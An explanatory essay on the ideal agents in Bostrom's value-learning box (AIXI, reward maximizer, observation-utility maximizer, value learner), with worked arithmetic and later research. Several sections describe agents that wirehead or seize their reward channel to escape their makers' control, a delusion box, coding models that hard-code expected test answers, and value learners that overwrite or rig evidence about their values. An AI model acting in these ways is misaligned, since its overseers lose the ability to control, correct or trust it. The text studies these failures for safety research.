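# AIXI and ideal Bayesian agents in Bostrom's account of value learning

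## Ideal Bayesian agents and AIXI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three formulas to state the problem of giving an AI human values. They appear in a three-page box titled "Formalizing value learning". Each formula describes an ideal agent, one that always takes the best action under some exact definition of "best". The formulas come from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which adapted them from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfectly rational agent that seeks reward. No computer could run any of these agents.

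### The value-loading problem

The box is number 10 in the book and appears in Chapter 12, which discusses how an AI might acquire values. Bostrom expects that people could restrain a superintelligent machine only for a time, so the outcome would eventually depend on the machine's goals. The value-loading problem is how to get the machine to pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky credits the term to Bostrom in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

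An AI's makers cannot simply write their values down. *Superintelligence* dismisses the idea of a lookup table because nobody could write an entry for every way the world could turn out. A utility function, meaning a rule that computes a number for any world, avoids the need for a table, but somebody has to write the rule in code. Bostrom takes happiness as the example. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, and if it is defined using other human words, such as "enjoyment", those words need definitions too. The definition has to end in arithmetic operations and the addresses of memory registers. Timing adds to the difficulty, because an early, unintelligent system may be unable to represent any human value, while a superintelligent one may resist having its goals changed.

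The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that this is hard. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group post on the chapter, quotes his objection that Bostrom assumes AI researchers will solve problems as large as computer vision, yet treats ethics as if programmers had to build it from registers. Davis argues that a machine able to manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral, so it would already have the concepts. He has a point about the concepts, but a machine can know what people value without caring about it, and Davis says little about that gap except that he finds it hard to see what the technical difficulty would be. Value learning, the proposal that Bostrom formalizes in Box 10, is meant to address the gap by having the makers specify what would count as the right values and leaving the machine to find out what they are. Bostrom comes to it after considering hand-coding,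 artificial evolution, reward signals, imitation of the way humans acquire values, and temporary goals that the makers later replace.

### Bostrom's ideal agent

Bostrom introduces the ideal agent earlier, in Box 1 of the first chapter. The agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete account of how everything could turn out. A prior probability distribution gives each world a probability before any evidence comes in, and simpler worlds get higher probabilities. One way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a full description of the world. The programmers can also build background knowledge into the prior.

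When the agent observes something, it sets the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Bostrom pictures sand spread evenly over a large sheet of paper. The sheet has one region for each world, with bigger regions for simpler worlds. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent takes the sand off their regions and spreads it evenly over the remaining ones. The probability of a hypothesis is the share of the sand on the regions where the hypothesis is true.

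This is a simple special case of Bayes' theorem. Each world is complete, so an observation either fits it or does not. Observations therefore only rule worlds out, and the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of those that remain. If the prior made one world four times as probable as another, it stays four times as probable until an observation rules one of them out.

So far the agent only learns. To make it act, Bostrom gives it a utility function, which assigns each world a number for how desirable it is. At each step, the agent calculates the expected utility of each possible action. It works out how probable every world would be if it had just taken that action, multiplies each world's utility by that probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

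Bostrom calls the learning rule and the decision rule together an "optimality notion", and notes that essentially the same notion has long been used in economics, statistics, epistemology and the philosophy of science as well as in AI. He gives two reasons for studying agents that nobody can build. First, they set a standard for judging approximations. Bostrom describes AI research as a search for shortcuts to the Bayesian ideal, each of which gives up some optimality or generality to become feasible to compute. Second, in special cases one can work out what an optimal agent would do without running it, for example when one course of action plainly yields more of whatever the agent maximizes. The arguments of Box 10 depend on this second use.

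### The AIXI equation

Box 1 leaves open what the agent wants and, apart from a leaning toward simplicity, which prior it has. Hutter's model specifies both.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action yₖ and the environment returns a percept xₖ. The interaction history is the sequence y₁x₁y₂x₂… Each percept consists of an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Hutter expects humans to be the part of the environment that gives the rewards, since they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

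Hutter reaches AIXI by removing assumptions. He first assumes that the environment is a known program q that maps each sequence of actions to a definite sequence of percepts. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, one could find the best behavior, the one that collects the most reward, by checking every possible behavior. If the environment is uncertain but its probabilities are known, the best agent maximizes expected reward, as in ordinary decision theory. When the probabilities are unknown, Hutter uses a prior from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction.

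Solomonoff proposed feeding random bits from a fair coin to a universal computer, which can run any program. The coin produces a particular 3-bit program with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of some data is the chance that the computer's output begins with that data, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over the programs that produce it. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so simple explanations start with a higher probability, but every program that fits the data has some weight.

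Solomonoff also proved that if a sequence of bits comes from a computable probability distribution, predictions made with this prior converge on the true probabilities. The expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, summed over an endless sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared differences must shrink toward zero.

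AIXI combines this prior with the maximization of reward. If m is the agent's last cycle, it chooses its action in cycle k as follows:

yₖ = argmax over yₖ of Σ over xₖ of … max over yₘ of Σ over xₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over all programs q that output x₁ … xₘ when given y₁ … yₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the Solomonoff weight of one complete history, past and future. It excludes any program that would have produced different percepts from those the agent has already received. AIXI learns by dropping these programs, just as Bostrom's agent drops worlds that conflict with its observations. The equation needs no separate term for chance, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the reward the agent would collect from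 now until the end in that history.

Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket. A sum over xₖ averages over the possible next percepts, and a max over the following action picks the best response to each. This matches the order of events, because the agent sees xₖ before it chooses its next action and can adapt to it. The "argmax" at the far left means that the agent takes the action that gives the rest of the expression its highest value.

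As an example of how the equation works, suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Divided by their total, these become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. (The equation leaves out this division because it scales the expected reward of every action equally and so cannot change which is highest.) The agent has one cycle left and two possible actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 if the 3-bit program is the true environment and 0 otherwise, while the safe action gives 0.5 in either case. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent takes it.

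With two cycles left, the alternation of sums and maxima starts to matter. Taking the risky action twice regardless of the first result has an expected reward of 1.6. But if the first attempt yields no reward, the 3-bit program is ruled out, and an agent that uses this evidence will switch to the safe action and receive 0.5. This happens with probability 0.2, so switching adds 0.1 to the expected reward, for a total of 1.7. The equation includes this 0.1, so AIXI accounts for the value of what it will learn without a separate exploration rule.

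### The prior and the goal

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI complete. Its equation determines every action once the sets of actions and percepts, the number of cycles and the universal computer are fixed. He contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, a framework that leaves the choice of prior open, and with the expected-utility principle, which is also only a framework.

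Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and a difference of a few bits is enough to reverse the example above. Hutter treats this dependence as slight because switching computers changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. But if another computer needs 5 bits for the first program and 3 for the second, their probabilities swap, the risky action is worth 0.2, and the agent chooses the safe one. With two cycles left, it does so both times and never finds out whether the first program was true. Trying the risky action is worthwhile only when more than four cycles remain, or more than 999 if the first program's probability is 1 in 1,000.

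Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the problem is general and that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Solomonoff's convergence result does not prevent this because it applies to a predictor, which receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), call the choice of prior a central issue and note that AIXI in general explores too little to end up acting optimally. So AIXI does specify a prior, while Box 1 only describes one, but the claim that AIXI has no adjustable parameters is too strong.

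AIXI also fixes the agent's goal. Bostrom's agent has a utility function over worlds, which could depend on anything in them, including things the agent never perceives. AIXI's utility is the sum of the numerical rewards in its percepts. Aslanides and colleagues show that little of AIXI's design depends on this choice. They define a general Bayesian agent that can have any utility function over histories, and get AIXI from it by using reward as the utility and Solomonoff's prior.

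Replacing reward with a utility function over histories is mostly straightforward, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address one complication in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Some programs produce percepts for a while and then stop, so under some of the agent's hypotheses its history breaks off. Some researchers interpret the probability of this as a chance of death. An agent that assigns a utility to every history must also assign one to histories that break off.

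Bostrom and Hutter also treat the agent's own actions differently. Bostrom's worlds are complete, so they include whatever the agent does, and the agent evaluates an action by treating it as further evidence about which world it is in. Each of Hutter's programs specifies a response to every action the agent might try, and choosing one action over another does not make any program more or less probable.

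### From Solomonoff to Bostrom

Solomonoff published his theory of induction in 1964. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) combined it with decision theory in the first statement of AIXI, and Hutter gave the model a book-length treatment in 2005. Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis set out the philosophical case for the model and studied a measure of intelligence based on how well an agent performs across all computable environments. AIXI scores highest on this measure by construction.

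In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey considered machines that repeatedly improve themselves and argued that agents of the AIXI type would often act in conflict with human goals, because they pursue reward and human goals are something else. Dewey called the paper's first formula a simplified version of AIXI. Bostrom adopted Dewey's framework three years later. He did not name AIXI in Box 10 or its endnotes, but in endnote 13 he credited Dewey for the framework and listed Hutter and Legg, among others, as background.

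## The three agents of Box 10

Box 10 uses the same setting and notation as AIXI, with an agent that lasts m cycles. Bostrom begins with an agent that maximizes reward, then replaces the reward with a utility function, and finally makes the agent uncertain which utility function is right. Let h be the interaction history before cycle k.

### The reward maximizer

*Superintelligence* calls the first agent AI-RL, for "reinforcement learner". It chooses its action as follows:

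yₖ = argmax over yₖ of Σ over xₖ, yₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₁, …, yₘ, xₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × P(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ | h, yₖ)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining cycles. Bostrom does not specify the probability function P, whereas AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior.

AI-RL also differs from AIXI in how it treats later actions. Hutter's equation for AIXI alternates sums with maxima, so it assumes that the agent will pick the best action in every later cycle. AI-RL's formula has only one maximum, at the front, and sums over later actions as it does over percepts. P therefore has to give a probability for each later action, which means the agent predicts its own future choices instead of planning them.

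Suppose an agent has two cycles left. It can take a reward of 0.6 now and nothing afterward, or nothing now and a choice between two buttons in the last cycle, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. AIXI values the second option at 1, because it will press the better button. AI-RL values it according to its prediction of which button it will press. If it thinks it is equally likely to press either one, it values the option at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. That prediction is wrong, since the same formula would make it press the better button in the last cycle. With a correct prediction, it would choose as AIXI does.

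Later work on Self-AIXI, an agent introduced in 2023, suggests that the difference can persist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as replacing planning entirely with models of its own behavior and its environment. It suggests that people may plan in a similar way, since they make plans without knowing which they will follow. Self-AIXI's designers offered a proof that it eventually acts optimally, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says the proof depends on unjustified assumptions and proposes to repair it by having the agent occasionally try a random action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for some environments and some choices of universal computer, Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI.

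Bostrom objects to AI-RL on the grounds that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realize it could get the maximum reward by manipulating the reward signal directly, which is known as wireheading. Reward is one part of the percept, and the formula counts it in the same way wherever it comes from. The objection would apply equally to a planner.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, 100 cycles remain, and the assigned work earns an average of 0.7 per cycle. An agent that works to the end earns 70 on average. If it instead spends five cycles breaking into the reward channel, earning nothing meanwhile, and then sets every later reward to 1, it earns 95. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 70/95, or about 74%.

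A weak agent has little chance of freeing its rewards from its makers' control. They can keep it away from the reward channel and arrange its surroundings so that it earns reward only by doing what they want. But the agent still has an incentive to escape that control, and a stronger agent may be able to. Bostrom therefore calls the relationship between people and a reinforcement learner "fundamentally antagonistic". Whether a capable reward maximizer would behave this way is disputed.

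An agent whose reward signal is internal can also have this problem. In an actor–critic system, one module, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, computes how far they fall short of some standard. The actor tries to minimize the shortfall the critic computes. It can do that by behaving well, but also by altering or removing the critic, much as a dictator might dissolve parliament and take over the press. The designers of a limited system can prevent this by giving the actor no way to change the critic. But Bostrom thinks that a sufficiently intelligent and resourceful actor could always find a way, because the critic is a physical process in some computer.

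The objection concerns agents whose final goal is reward. In an endnote, Bostrom points out that Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in the field, defines reinforcement learning as a type of problem, so any method that solves the problem well counts. Under this definition, an agent with a quite different goal might count as a reinforcement learner because it is good at imitating a reward seeker, yet have no tendency to wirehead. Bostrom still thought his remarks applied to most methods in use at the time.

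### The observation-utility maximizer

The second agent, AI-OUM, has a utility function U in place of the sum of rewards:

yₖ = argmax over yₖ of Σ over xₖ, yₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₁, …, yₘ, xₘ of U(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ) × P(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ | h, yₖ)

U assigns a number to each complete interaction history. U can be the sum of the rewards, in which case AI-OUM is the same agent as AI-RL. So the new formula does not prevent wireheading by itself, but it allows a utility function that does.

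A cleaning robot could either tidy a room or hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. If its reward depends on the camera image, both plans may earn the same reward. A utility function over whole histories also takes the robot's actions into account, so it can give a low score to any history in which the robot hangs up the photograph, even if the later images look tidy. Bostrom suggests penalizing histories in which the agent shows signs of self-deception or makes too little effort to get an accurate view of the world. The robot gains nothing by planning to replace U with an easier utility function, because U is fixed and the robot uses it to evaluate that plan.

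Such a penalty works only if the deception leaves some trace in the history. If a clean room and a well-hidden mess lead to the same actions and percepts, U must score them equally. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, similarly objects that AIXI can optimize its input but not parts of the world it cannot observe.

Some utility functions do not define an agent. Wyeth and Hutter studied which ones do when AIXI can interact with its environment forever. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it does so in cycle t. It should collect the reward at some point, but waiting one more cycle always earns slightly more, so there is no best policy. To avoid this problem, they impose a continuity condition, which requires, roughly, that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

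Wyeth and Hutter also had to deal with the hypotheses under which a history breaks off. The agent cannot just discard these, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will stop producing percepts. They know of no strong argument for treating the missing probability as a chance of death. They instead treat it as complete ignorance about what comes next and evaluate a policy by the worst continuation, although they concede that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

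The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. The reward in cycle t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing 1 is worth 1 in total. Each time the agent chooses 2, the predictions have a probability of one half of stopping before the reward arrives. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent should choose 1. If stopping means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent should choose 2.

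De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, identifies another problem, for an agent whose hypotheses include every computable function. Under assumptions he considers mostly plausible, if the agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because a short program can describe an enormous payoff, so payoffs can grow faster than the probabilities of the programs shrink. Box 10 avoids both this problem and the endless waiting by giving the agent a finite lifespan, provided that the possible actions and percepts are also finite in number.

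In Box 10, somebody still has to write U. A lookup table is impossible here too, because two possible actions, two possible percepts and 100 cycles give 4¹⁰⁰ histories, or more than 10⁶⁰. If the makers care about happiness, U has to be a rule for calculating how happy people are from a record of motor commands and camera signals. Bostrom says the task looks "forbiddingly difficult". The mathematics of general utility functions has not made it easy, and Wyeth, in *AIXI with general utility functions*, does not expect a function that is both safe and useful to be easy to write down.

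Bostrom thinks it may be more natural to define utility over possible worlds, which gives a simpler formula:

y = argmax over y of Σ over w of U(w) × P(w | E, y)

Here w is a possible world and E is all the evidence the agent has. This is the agent from Box 1. A world with a clean room and a world with a hidden mess can now have different utilities even if the robot would see the same thing in both. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a similar change for the same kind of problem. The agent learns a model of its environment, and the utility function refers to the model instead of the observations. Hibbard noted that defining such a function requires some assumptions about the environment. The makers still have to supply U, so the value-loading problem remains.

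### The value learner

The third agent, AI-VL, does not need to be given the right utility function. Its makers give it a set of candidates and a value criterion V, the condition that a candidate must meet to count as the right one. The agent then chooses:

y = argmax over y of Σ over w of P(w | E, y) × Σ over U of U(w) × P(V(U) | w)

The last term is the probability that the candidate U meets the criterion if w is the actual world. Bostrom explains the calculation in five steps:

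1. For each possible world, find its probability given the evidence and the supposition that the agent takes action y.
2. For each candidate utility function, find the probability that it meets V in that world.
3. Find the utility that each candidate gives to that world.
4. Combine these numbers to get the expected utility of y.
5. Do the same for every other action, and take the one with the highest expected utility, breaking ties arbitrarily.

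Bostrom illustrates value learning with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a description of a set of values, seals it in the envelope, and gives an agent the goal of realizing those values. The agent has not read the note, but it can guess what it says from other human writing and from how people behave. It would think "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" a more likely message than an instruction to cover all lakes with plastic bags.

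Suppose the note describes either value A, with probability 0.6, or value B, with probability 0.4. Acting for the value the note describes scores 1, and acting for the other scores 0. Opening the envelope first lowers the score by 0.1.

| Action | Score if the note describes A | Score if the note describes B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for A at once | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Act for B at once | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
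| Read the note, then act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The agent reads the note. It needs no separate instruction to learn about its values, because either value is easier to realize once the agent knows which one it is. But if reading meant giving up more than 0.4, the agent would act for A at once, and if it were already 95% sure of A, it would not give up even 0.1 to read the note.

The formula averages each action's scores across the hypotheses about the agent's values and then selects a single action. If the agent could not open the envelope, it would act entirely for A. It would prefer a compromise only if the compromise had a higher average score, for example if it scored 0.7 by the standards of both values. Bostrom also compares the agent to a barge pulled by several tugboats, one for each hypothesis, with engines as powerful as the hypotheses are probable. This image wrongly suggests that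 the agent always compromises between the candidate values. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post about this passage, makes the same assumption when objecting that an agent that averages over goals will do a little for each and fully commit to none.

The post compares a value learner with a reward maximizer. Suppose the AI's owner keeps describing certain actions as "friendly". A reward maximizer might want to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue to what it really cares about, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable. This assumes that the agent cannot change the right answer, for instance by overwriting the note.

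### Utility functions and propositions

The formula contains P(V(U) | w), not P(U | w), because only propositions have probabilities. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each world, and a rule is neither true nor false. "U is the function described in the envelope" is a proposition, and so is "U describes this person's preferences". V turns each candidate U into a proposition like these, which the agent can investigate like any other. If the description of each world includes enough facts to determine whether V(U) is true, P(V(U) | w) is always 1 or 0. The agent in the envelope example is then uncertain about its values only because it is uncertain which world it is in.

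The candidates' utilities must also be on a common scale. Doubling every utility doesn't affect the decisions of an agent with a single utility function, but doubling the utilities of one candidate can change what a value learner does. If acting for B scored 2 when B was right, its expected utility would be 0.8, and an agent that could not read the note would act for B instead of A, even though the probabilities were the same as before. *Superintelligence* mentions this problem in an endnote and adds that it is not always clear how to express moral theories as numbers that can be compared and averaged.

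Each candidate utility function should assign a utility to every world the agent considers. Bostrom wants the set of candidates to be large and varied enough to justify confidence that at least one represents the intended values well. If none does, more evidence cannot help, because the agent can only shift probability among the candidates it has.

### Dewey's version

Dewey's value learner uses interaction histories instead of possible worlds and has two probability functions:

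yₖ = argmax over yₖ of Σ over xₖ, yₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₁, …, yₘ, xₘ of P₁(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ | h, yₖ) × Σ over U of U(y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ) × P₂(U | y₁x₁ … yₘxₘ)

P₁ predicts how the interaction will go. P₂ gives the probability of each utility function after a complete history. There is no V, so the makers have to build their idea of what counts as evidence about values into P₂. Bostrom's version separates that idea from inference. He hopes that once the makers have defined V, the agent can get the probability of V(U) from the same source as its other probabilities.

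*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's paper, points out that this agent is less novel than it looks. For any complete history, the second sum produces a single number, so the candidates and P₂ together define one utility function over histories. Dewey's value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with that utility function. The same is true of Bostrom's version, with worlds in place of histories, because the sum of U(w) × P(V(U) | w) is one fixed number for each world. As the agent learns, these numbers stay the same and its belief about which world is actual changes.

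The essay also explains why the agent must use the probabilities that would hold at the end of each possible future. It gives the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. If the drone evaluates every possible future by its present mixture of goals, it has no reason to give anything up to find out where the customer is. The envelope agent would make the same mistake if it kept a fixed mixture of 60% A and 40% B. Acting for A would be worth 0.6 whatever the note said, and reading the note first would reduce that to 0.5. Reading is worth 0.9 only because the agent judges the future in which it reads "B" entirely by B.

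### The missing definition of V

None of these calculations determines what V should be. In the envelope example, V has to refer to a particular note as it was at a particular time. In a realistic case there would be no note, and the agent would probably have to infer the values from something that contains them only implicitly, such as human brains. V also has to motivate the agent to act on what people mean, not just to understand it, and Bostrom would ideally want that motivation in place before the agent can fully represent human concepts.

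Bostrom discusses two "half-baked" ideas for defining V indirectly. The first would have the AI do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, in the hope that some of them have values similar to ours. The second, from the researcher Paul Christiano, starts with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain and defines the right utility function as the one that person would give after working with an idealized computer of unlimited power. Nobody would have to run this process, because V only needs to be defined, and the AI could reason about what the answer would probably be.

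Bostrom presents the AI-VL formula as a way to isolate the challenge of defining V from the rest of the problem. He does not claim to have met that challenge, and he describes value learning as "a research program rather than an available technique".

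## Whether a reward maximizer cheats and a value learner does not

Bostrom's case for value learning depends on the claims that AI-RL will take over its reward signal if it can and that AI-VL has no reason to tamper with the evidence about its values. The claim about AI-RL is well supported, but it may not apply to systems that people train by reward. The claim about AI-VL holds only if the agent's actions cannot change which values count as right.

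### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), work out the wireheading argument for agents modeled on AIXI. They add a "delusion box" to the environment. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and each action includes a program for the box to run. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but a reward maximizer can program it to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle.

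The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Not trying is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), so the agent tries to use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.7, the threshold is about 77%. The true threshold may be lower, because the calculation assumes that in a world without a box the agent would earn nothing by trying to cheat and the maximum by working honestly.

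Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make p as high as their argument needs. This is a substantial assumption because AIXI generally explores too little. Their results also matter for AI-OUM, because an agent whose goal is defined only over its observations uses the box too. A utility function therefore has to take the agent's actions into account, as Bostrom suggests.

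*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable agent would come to suspect that it can seize its reward. Suppose an operator types in a score after each task. The agent could conclude that reward measures the operator's satisfaction, or that reward is whatever number arrives over the cable. No observation can refute the second hypothesis. The agent can test the first by changing the number on the cable once and seeing what reward it gets. It will get the changed number, because AI-RL's reward is by definition the number in its percept.

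The argument makes six assumptions about an advanced agent:

1. It is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the cable.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. If it has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
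6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

The third assumption can fail for a narrow system. Cohen accepts that a program that has only seen chessboards may find a world made of chess simpler than a world that contains a computer simulating chess. The fourth can fail for an agent that cares only about the next few cycles, because the experiment would use up much of its time. Both assumptions are more plausible for an agent that pursues long-term goals in the real world.

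### Agents trained by reward

Alex Turner denies that training by reward will produce an agent like AI-RL. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task when it can have only one. For example, an agent whose task is to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a network without having it plan with a model of the world.

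These methods adjust the network after each attempt so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The network doesn't need to represent the reward at all. If a robot receives reward only when it eats pizza, training can strengthen a desire for pizza as easily as a desire for reward. A robot that wants pizza might avoid seizing the reward channel, because the resulting adjustments could change what it wants. For the same reason, people sometimes refuse a drug they expect to enjoy.

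Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. An agent that has 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game must form hypotheses about what produces reward, test them, and act on the best one. Cohen thinks it makes no difference why the agent wants the reward, but the reason matters when the agent can get the reward without doing the task. An agent that pursues a high score because it likes winning has no reason to skip the game and write in the score. Cohen's argument is stronger for systems that choose actions by predicting their future reward, as AI-RL does, and Turner's revised claim does not cover those systems.

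Language models trained by reinforcement learning often cheat for a better score. For example, a coding model may write a program that just returns the answers a set of tests expects. Turner considers this different from seeking reward for its own sake, because the model is finding an unintended solution. The behavior fits either view, since AI-RL would hard-code the answers, but so would a model that had only learned to make tests pass. To tell them apart, one would have to offer the model a high reward for failing the tests and check that it understood the offer.

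### When a value learner can gain by cheating

Dewey defends the value learner in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*. He says that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully make any utility function more probable.

This is true under two conditions. Dewey's two probability functions, P₁ for histories and P₂ for utility functions, must come from a single joint distribution. And which function is right must not depend on the agent's actions. Then, for any plan π and utility function U:

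Σ over H of P₁(H | π) × P₂(U | H) = P(U)

Here H is a complete history. The average of the probabilities the agent might end up with equals the probability it has now. If the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the note in the envelope describing A, reading the note has a 0.6 chance of raising that probability to 1 and a 0.4 chance of lowering it to 0, for an average of 0.6. The agent can therefore expect to become more certain without expecting its probability for A to rise.

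The axioms do not guarantee the second condition. Suppose the agent can overwrite the note with a value that every outcome satisfies perfectly, and loses nothing by doing so. The result depends on what V means.

| Action | Expected utility if V means what the note said at the start | Expected utility if V means what the note says at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Act for A at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Read the note, then act | 0.9 | 0.9 |
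| Overwrite the note unread, then act for A | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If V refers to the note's final contents, the agent overwrites the note. Doing so violates no axiom of probability, because the action really changes the note. In AI-VL's formula, P(V(U) | w) is fixed for each world w, but the agent's action affects which world is actual, so it can choose one in which an easily satisfied U meets the criterion. Bostrom avoids this by having V refer to the note as it was at a particular time.

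### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem. Its learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history, much as Dewey's P₂ does. The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, or how probable each one is, so that the agent learns about its values only by learning about the environment. Otherwise it is influenceable. It is riggable if the agent's choice of plan can change the average reward function it expects to end up with.

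In one example, a child will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent it asks first. Being a banker scores 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor scores 1 by the doctor's.

- If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its values by choosing whom to ask.
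- If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the process is influenceable but unriggable. The child has an even chance of each career whomever it asks, but when the parents disagree, the answer depends on its choice.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behavior as some uninfluenceable process, possibly over a larger set of environments. But the uninfluenceable process may involve strange reward functions, so being unriggable does not make a process safe. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's reward function favors that side. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to have the opposite reward function. If it does, it still has an even chance of wanting white or black to win, but it will want its own side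 to lose, which is much easier to achieve.

A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose a child will adopt the banker's standard if it asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father, and that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 under either standard. The child asks its mother, because it then scores 9 by the banker's standard, while asking its father would score only 1 by the doctor's. But asking the father is better by both standards, since it scores 10 rather than 9 by the banker's and 1 rather than 0 by the doctor's.

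An agent may also choose not to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained one on a small grid where it could ask a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. Either parent was certain to say "doctor", and the agent could predict this, but it gave each career a probability of one half until it asked. It went straight for the money, scoring 4.9 with the two careers' standards weighted equally but −0.1 by the doctor's standard alone.

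Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the right values as those the process would have produced under a fixed default plan. In this experiment the default was to ask the mother, and an agent trained this way went straight to the stethoscope. The same method works for the envelope, because overwriting the note doesn't change "what the note would have said in an hour if we had not turned you on". But the makers must settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

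### Reward as evidence about values

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to prevent cheating by restricting the agent's actions. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, so people can teach it by rewarding it.

Learning values does not by itself stop an agent from cheating. Suppose a chess agent considers two utility functions. The first has probability 2/3 and gives losing a utility of −1. The second has probability 1/3 and gives losing a utility of +1. Both give a neutral outcome a utility of 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a lost game a utility of 1, so the agent will conclude that this function is right and that it has done as well as possible. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a restriction, their value learner ranks actions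 exactly as a reward maximizer does.

Dewey's first condition fails here. The agent predicts its rewards knowing that it has altered the sensor, but it interprets them as if the sensor still worked. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's prediction of the reward matches the one implied by its beliefs about the utility function. With the altered sensor, the agent is certain of a reward of 1, while its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule excludes altering the sensor. Losing without altering it has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

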